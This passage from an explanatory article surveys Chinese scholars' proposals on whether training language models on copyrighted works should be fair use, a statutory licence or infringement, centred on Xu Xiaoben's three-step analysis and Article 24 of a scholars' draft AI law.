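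Suppose a developer copies 10,000 novels from public websites to train a general-purpose language model. Customers mostly use the model to write emails and summarise reports, but some ask it for stories.

At the first step, Xu asks whether copying the novels has a legitimate purpose and gives two reasons to think it does: AI models are an underlying technical resource (底层技术资源) on which other products depend, and their benefits are widely shared.

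This argument suits a general-purpose model better than one designed only to produce romance fiction. It also leaves open who should bear the cost, since power stations are infrastructure too, and their operators still pay for coal. Qu Haohui (2024), another ZUEL scholar, suggests in *人工智能风险治理中知识产权限制的应用* that the first step lacks any content about values. Qu would add this by considering the fundamental rights at stake and the costs and benefits of the technology, whereas Xu looks mainly at the benefits.

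At the second step, Xu finds that training does not interfere with the normal use of works. Novelists usually earn money by selling books and licensing translations or films, and the developer's dataset replaces none of these because nobody reads the novels in it. The argument weakens if publishers start selling training licences, since each free copy may then replace a licence sale. Developers could reply that such a market exists only if the law first gives copyright owners a right to charge.

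At the third step, Xu concludes that training does not unreasonably harm owners, provided that other protective mechanisms work alongside the exception. Xu proposes two such mechanisms.

Owners could use technical measures to restrict automatic scraping of their digital works. A publisher might put its novels behind a login or block the developer's crawler. Developers would also have a reasonable duty of care to prevent misuse of their models, based on the safe-harbour rules (避风港规则) for online platforms. Under those rules, a platform can generally avoid liability for infringing uploads if it did not know about them and removes them after a complaint. Similarly, the language model's developer might have to stop the model from reproducing whole chapters, and to act when a novelist shows that it does.

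Both safeguards have gaps. A publisher can block crawlers from its own website but not from a copy already posted on a pirate site, and blocking them doesn't affect a model that has finished training. Removing one novel from a model's weights is also harder than deleting a file from a platform, so a developer may have to filter the output instead.

Neither safeguard covers a model that floods the market with new novels without copying any passage. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case Zhang and Wang discuss, an American judge called this harm market dilution. The judge ruled for Meta in June 2025 because the plaintiffs had not produced enough evidence of it. Xu's scheme has no obvious remedy for this harm, which may be the one novelists fear most.

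### The scholars' draft

The draft came out about four months before Xu's article. The English translation of the draft names seven drafters:

| Drafter | Institution |
|---|---|
| Zhang Linghan | China University of Political Science and Law |
| Yang Jianjun | Northwest University of Political Science and Law |
| Cheng Ying | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology |
| Zhao Jingwu | Beihang University |
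| Han Xuzhi | East China University of Political Science and Law |
| Zheng Zhifeng | Southwest University of Political Science and Law |
| Xu Xiaoben | ZUEL |

The group published the draft through the WeChat account of East China University's Digital Rule of Law Institute, which is separate from the ZUEL institute of the same name. The draft is also separate from the AI Model Law 2.0, a proposal by a group led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences.

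When the draft was released, Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, said that scholars usually offer two or three proposals before China passes an important law. Xu told the newspaper that foreign companies would be welcome to develop and provide AI in China, with no obligations beyond those in existing foreign investment law. This is Xu's only known public comment on the draft, and it isn't about copyright.

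Article 23 of the draft would commit the state, in general terms, to establishing and improving rules that protect intellectual property in training data, algorithms and AI-generated content. It also confirms protection for the software, patents and trade secrets that come out of AI development. It does not specify whether rights in training data belong to the creators of the original works, the company that compiled the dataset, or both.

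Article 24 of the scholars' draft law would let a developer train a model on copyrighted data without permission or payment if the use differs from the data's original purpose or function, does not affect the data's normal use, and does not unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate rights and interests. The developer must conspicuously mark the source of the data.

The developer of the language model would argue that people write novels for readers, while training extracts language patterns from the novels. If the copying also met the other two conditions, the developer would have to mark its sources. The article doesn't specify whether this means naming the websites, the novels or the authors, or where the notice should appear. The developer could feasibly publish a list of 10,000 titles, but not attach one to every answer.

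Such a list could matter a good deal to authors. Long, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Intellectual Property 2026* that China has no mature, uniform procedure for making a developer disclose a complete training dataset in court. A novelist may therefore struggle to prove that a model was trained on a particular book. The marking duty would supply some of the evidence needed, at least from developers who complied.

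### How close is Article 24 to Xu's article?

Article 24 and Xu's article would both allow training without payment, and both rely on the last two steps of the test. For the first condition, Xu requires that the technology serve a legitimate purpose, whereas Article 24 requires that the developer use the work for a new purpose. Article 24's condition is close to the American idea of transformative use, under which a new purpose counts in favour of fair use.

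Article 24 also contains neither of Xu's safeguards, though other drafters favoured something like the second. In the symposium *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues, 2024), Zhang Linghan wrote that providers of foundation models, general models that others build on, should bear an appropriate duty of care. Cheng Ying called for a safe harbour based on notice and deletion.

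No source found shows who wrote which article of the draft, so Article 24 can't be credited to Xu with confidence, although Xu had published on fair use in AI training before the group released the draft. Six of the seven drafters contributed to the symposium, all except Xu, and Cheng set out a clause almost identical to Article 24. Cheng's version explicitly uses the term "transformative use" and replaces the duty to mark sources with respect for the author's right to be named.

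The draft also departs from Xu's other work and is best read as the group's compromise. Article 36, as AGORA reproduces it, would protect AI-generated content according to how much the user contributed to the final result, whereas Xu, in arguing for equal protection, finds originality in the whole exchange between person and machine.

Cheng gave a practical reason for loosening copyright. Chinese developers mostly train their models on foreign open-source datasets, and Chinese datasets draw largely on government and news websites. Copyright makes it hard to include better material, such as the academic papers in the database CNKI.

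An exception like Article 24 might not solve this problem, because it would excuse a developer who copied the papers but would not require CNKI to supply them. Under Xu's first safeguard, CNKI could block crawlers altogether. The best collections might then stay closed, while individual authors, who have fewer ways to block crawlers, lost control of their works.

### Should one rule cover all training?

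Zhang and Wang object to scholars who infer fair use from how the technology works. Those scholars argue that older programs such as Dreamwriter pasted together pieces of existing text, while newer models learn styles and patterns, which copyright does not protect. They conclude that training gives the works a new purpose.

Zhang and Wang reply that people also read novels for ideas and technique, and the law still limits how freely they may copy books for that purpose. Developers prefer professionally written books partly for the quality of their expression. The ultimate purpose of the copying depends on how somebody deploys the model.

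They also deny that a model's weights are always something new. If every text in the dataset were the same novel, the weights would amount to that novel in another form. If the texts had nothing in common, it would be hard to connect the weights with any one of them. Real training lies between these extremes, so they want courts to decide case by case, considering how the developer deploys the model and prevents infringing output, what kind of works it used, and at what stage of training it used them.

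This criticism applies more directly to Article 24 than to Xu. Zhang and Wang set aside public policy arguments as choices between values, which are hard to prove right or wrong, and Xu's appeal to infrastructure and shared benefits is largely a policy argument. Their emphasis on deployment is still a problem for Xu, because the reasons for training a general model on 10,000 novels hardly apply to fine-tuning it on one living novelist's books so that it can write the sequels.

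Two of Xu's colleagues would draw that line in advance. Li An would treat learning from works in general as fair use but let owners opt out, and would require permission to imitate individual authors. Jiang Ludi makes much the same distinction in *类型化视角下机器学习的合理使用制度研究* (2024) and adds a way for authors to share the benefits. These rules would give developers more certainty than a case-by-case test, and they seem to fit Xu's reasoning better than a single exception for all training.

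Liu Xiaochun of the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would go further than Xu. According to an abstract in the IPR Research Center's July 2024 newsletter, Liu considers training a "non-work use" (非作品性使用), an intermediate step that isn't aimed at any particular work. In Liu's view, it therefore falls outside copyright and needs no exception. Developers would then not have to meet the three-step test, but this would also remove the stage at which Xu's safeguards apply.

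### Should authors be paid?

*生成式人工智能训练数据利用作品的法定许可* (2025) proposes a statutory licence, an option Liu Youhua had raised at the 2020 seminar. It argues that fair use solves the problem of obtaining permission but sacrifices the owners' interests and some of the public's. A statutory licence would compensate authors and stop a company that controls many copyrights from shutting out rival developers. The proposal depends on a dedicated AI law to set the scope, prices and method of payment.

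Cai Yuanzhen (2024), in *机器学习著作权法定许可的适用基础与规则构建*, would require the statutory licence for commercial data mining and reserve fair use for projects whose public benefit clearly outweighs their commercial side. Cai suggests setting the fee with the methods courts use to calculate licence fees as damages. Xu's 2016 article on patent royalties covers a similar subject and might help to set the fee, although Xu's later work would make the licence unnecessary.

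The main objection to a statutory licence is its cost. Somebody would have to identify the owners of, say, 10,000 novels, set a price and pay out what might be a tiny sum for each book. Cao Xinming and Fan Ye reject the licence for this reason, and conclude from a game-theory analysis that fair use is the better way to allocate works for training.

A more selective scheme might partly avoid this drawback. Sun Jingzhou (2024), in *人工智能训练的版权困境及其出路*, proposes that large AI companies make every effort to obtain licences and share their revenue, and that large content platforms be required to offer smaller developers fair and non-discriminatory terms. Unlike Article 24, this would help address closed collections such as CNKI's.

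Cao and Fan agree with Xu on the result but propose a narrower legal change. They would use the Copyright Law's thirteenth category to add an exception for generative AI training to the law's implementing regulations. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues these regulations, so it could make the change without waiting for the legislature to pass an AI law. The conditions for qualifying would be fairly loose, but the last two steps of the three-step test would limit the exception. Their proposal leaves out the first step, where Xu's reasoning is most open to dispute.

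### Chinese law on training in 2026

China had adopted none of these proposals when Long and colleagues described its law in 2026. They found no clear general exception for text and data mining and warned developers not to assume that training is exempt. China's rules on generative AI require providers to use data and base models from lawful sources and to respect intellectual property rights during training. In *AI 纠纷解决（二）*, the lawyers Ye Zhihao, Zhao Yuxian and Lu Lifeng (2026) think a court would very likely find that unlicensed training infringes the reproduction right, because developers load works onto servers, analyse them and store them there.

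The cases are less clear than this advice suggests. In 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court found that a generative AI provider had infringed copyright, but refused to order it to remove the works from the training data because the provider had not trained the model. *人工智能数据训练的合理使用路径证成* (2025) reports that the courts in a Chinese case about the superhero Ultraman and an American case about the legal database Westlaw reached opposite conclusions on whether using works as training data was fair use. The American court rejected the defence. The article still recommends legislation or a judicial interpretation, because it is uncertain how China's list of exceptions applies to AI.

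Progress towards an AI law has been slow. In its plan for 2023, the State Council listed a draft among the bills it was preparing to send to the legislature. Two years later, Shao Yongle's *欧盟人工智能大模型的知识产权保护路径及中国方案* (2025) still discussed what a "future" AI law should contain. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, promises state support for training data and computing power but creates no copyright exception. No sign has been found that China had passed a general AI law by early December 2026.
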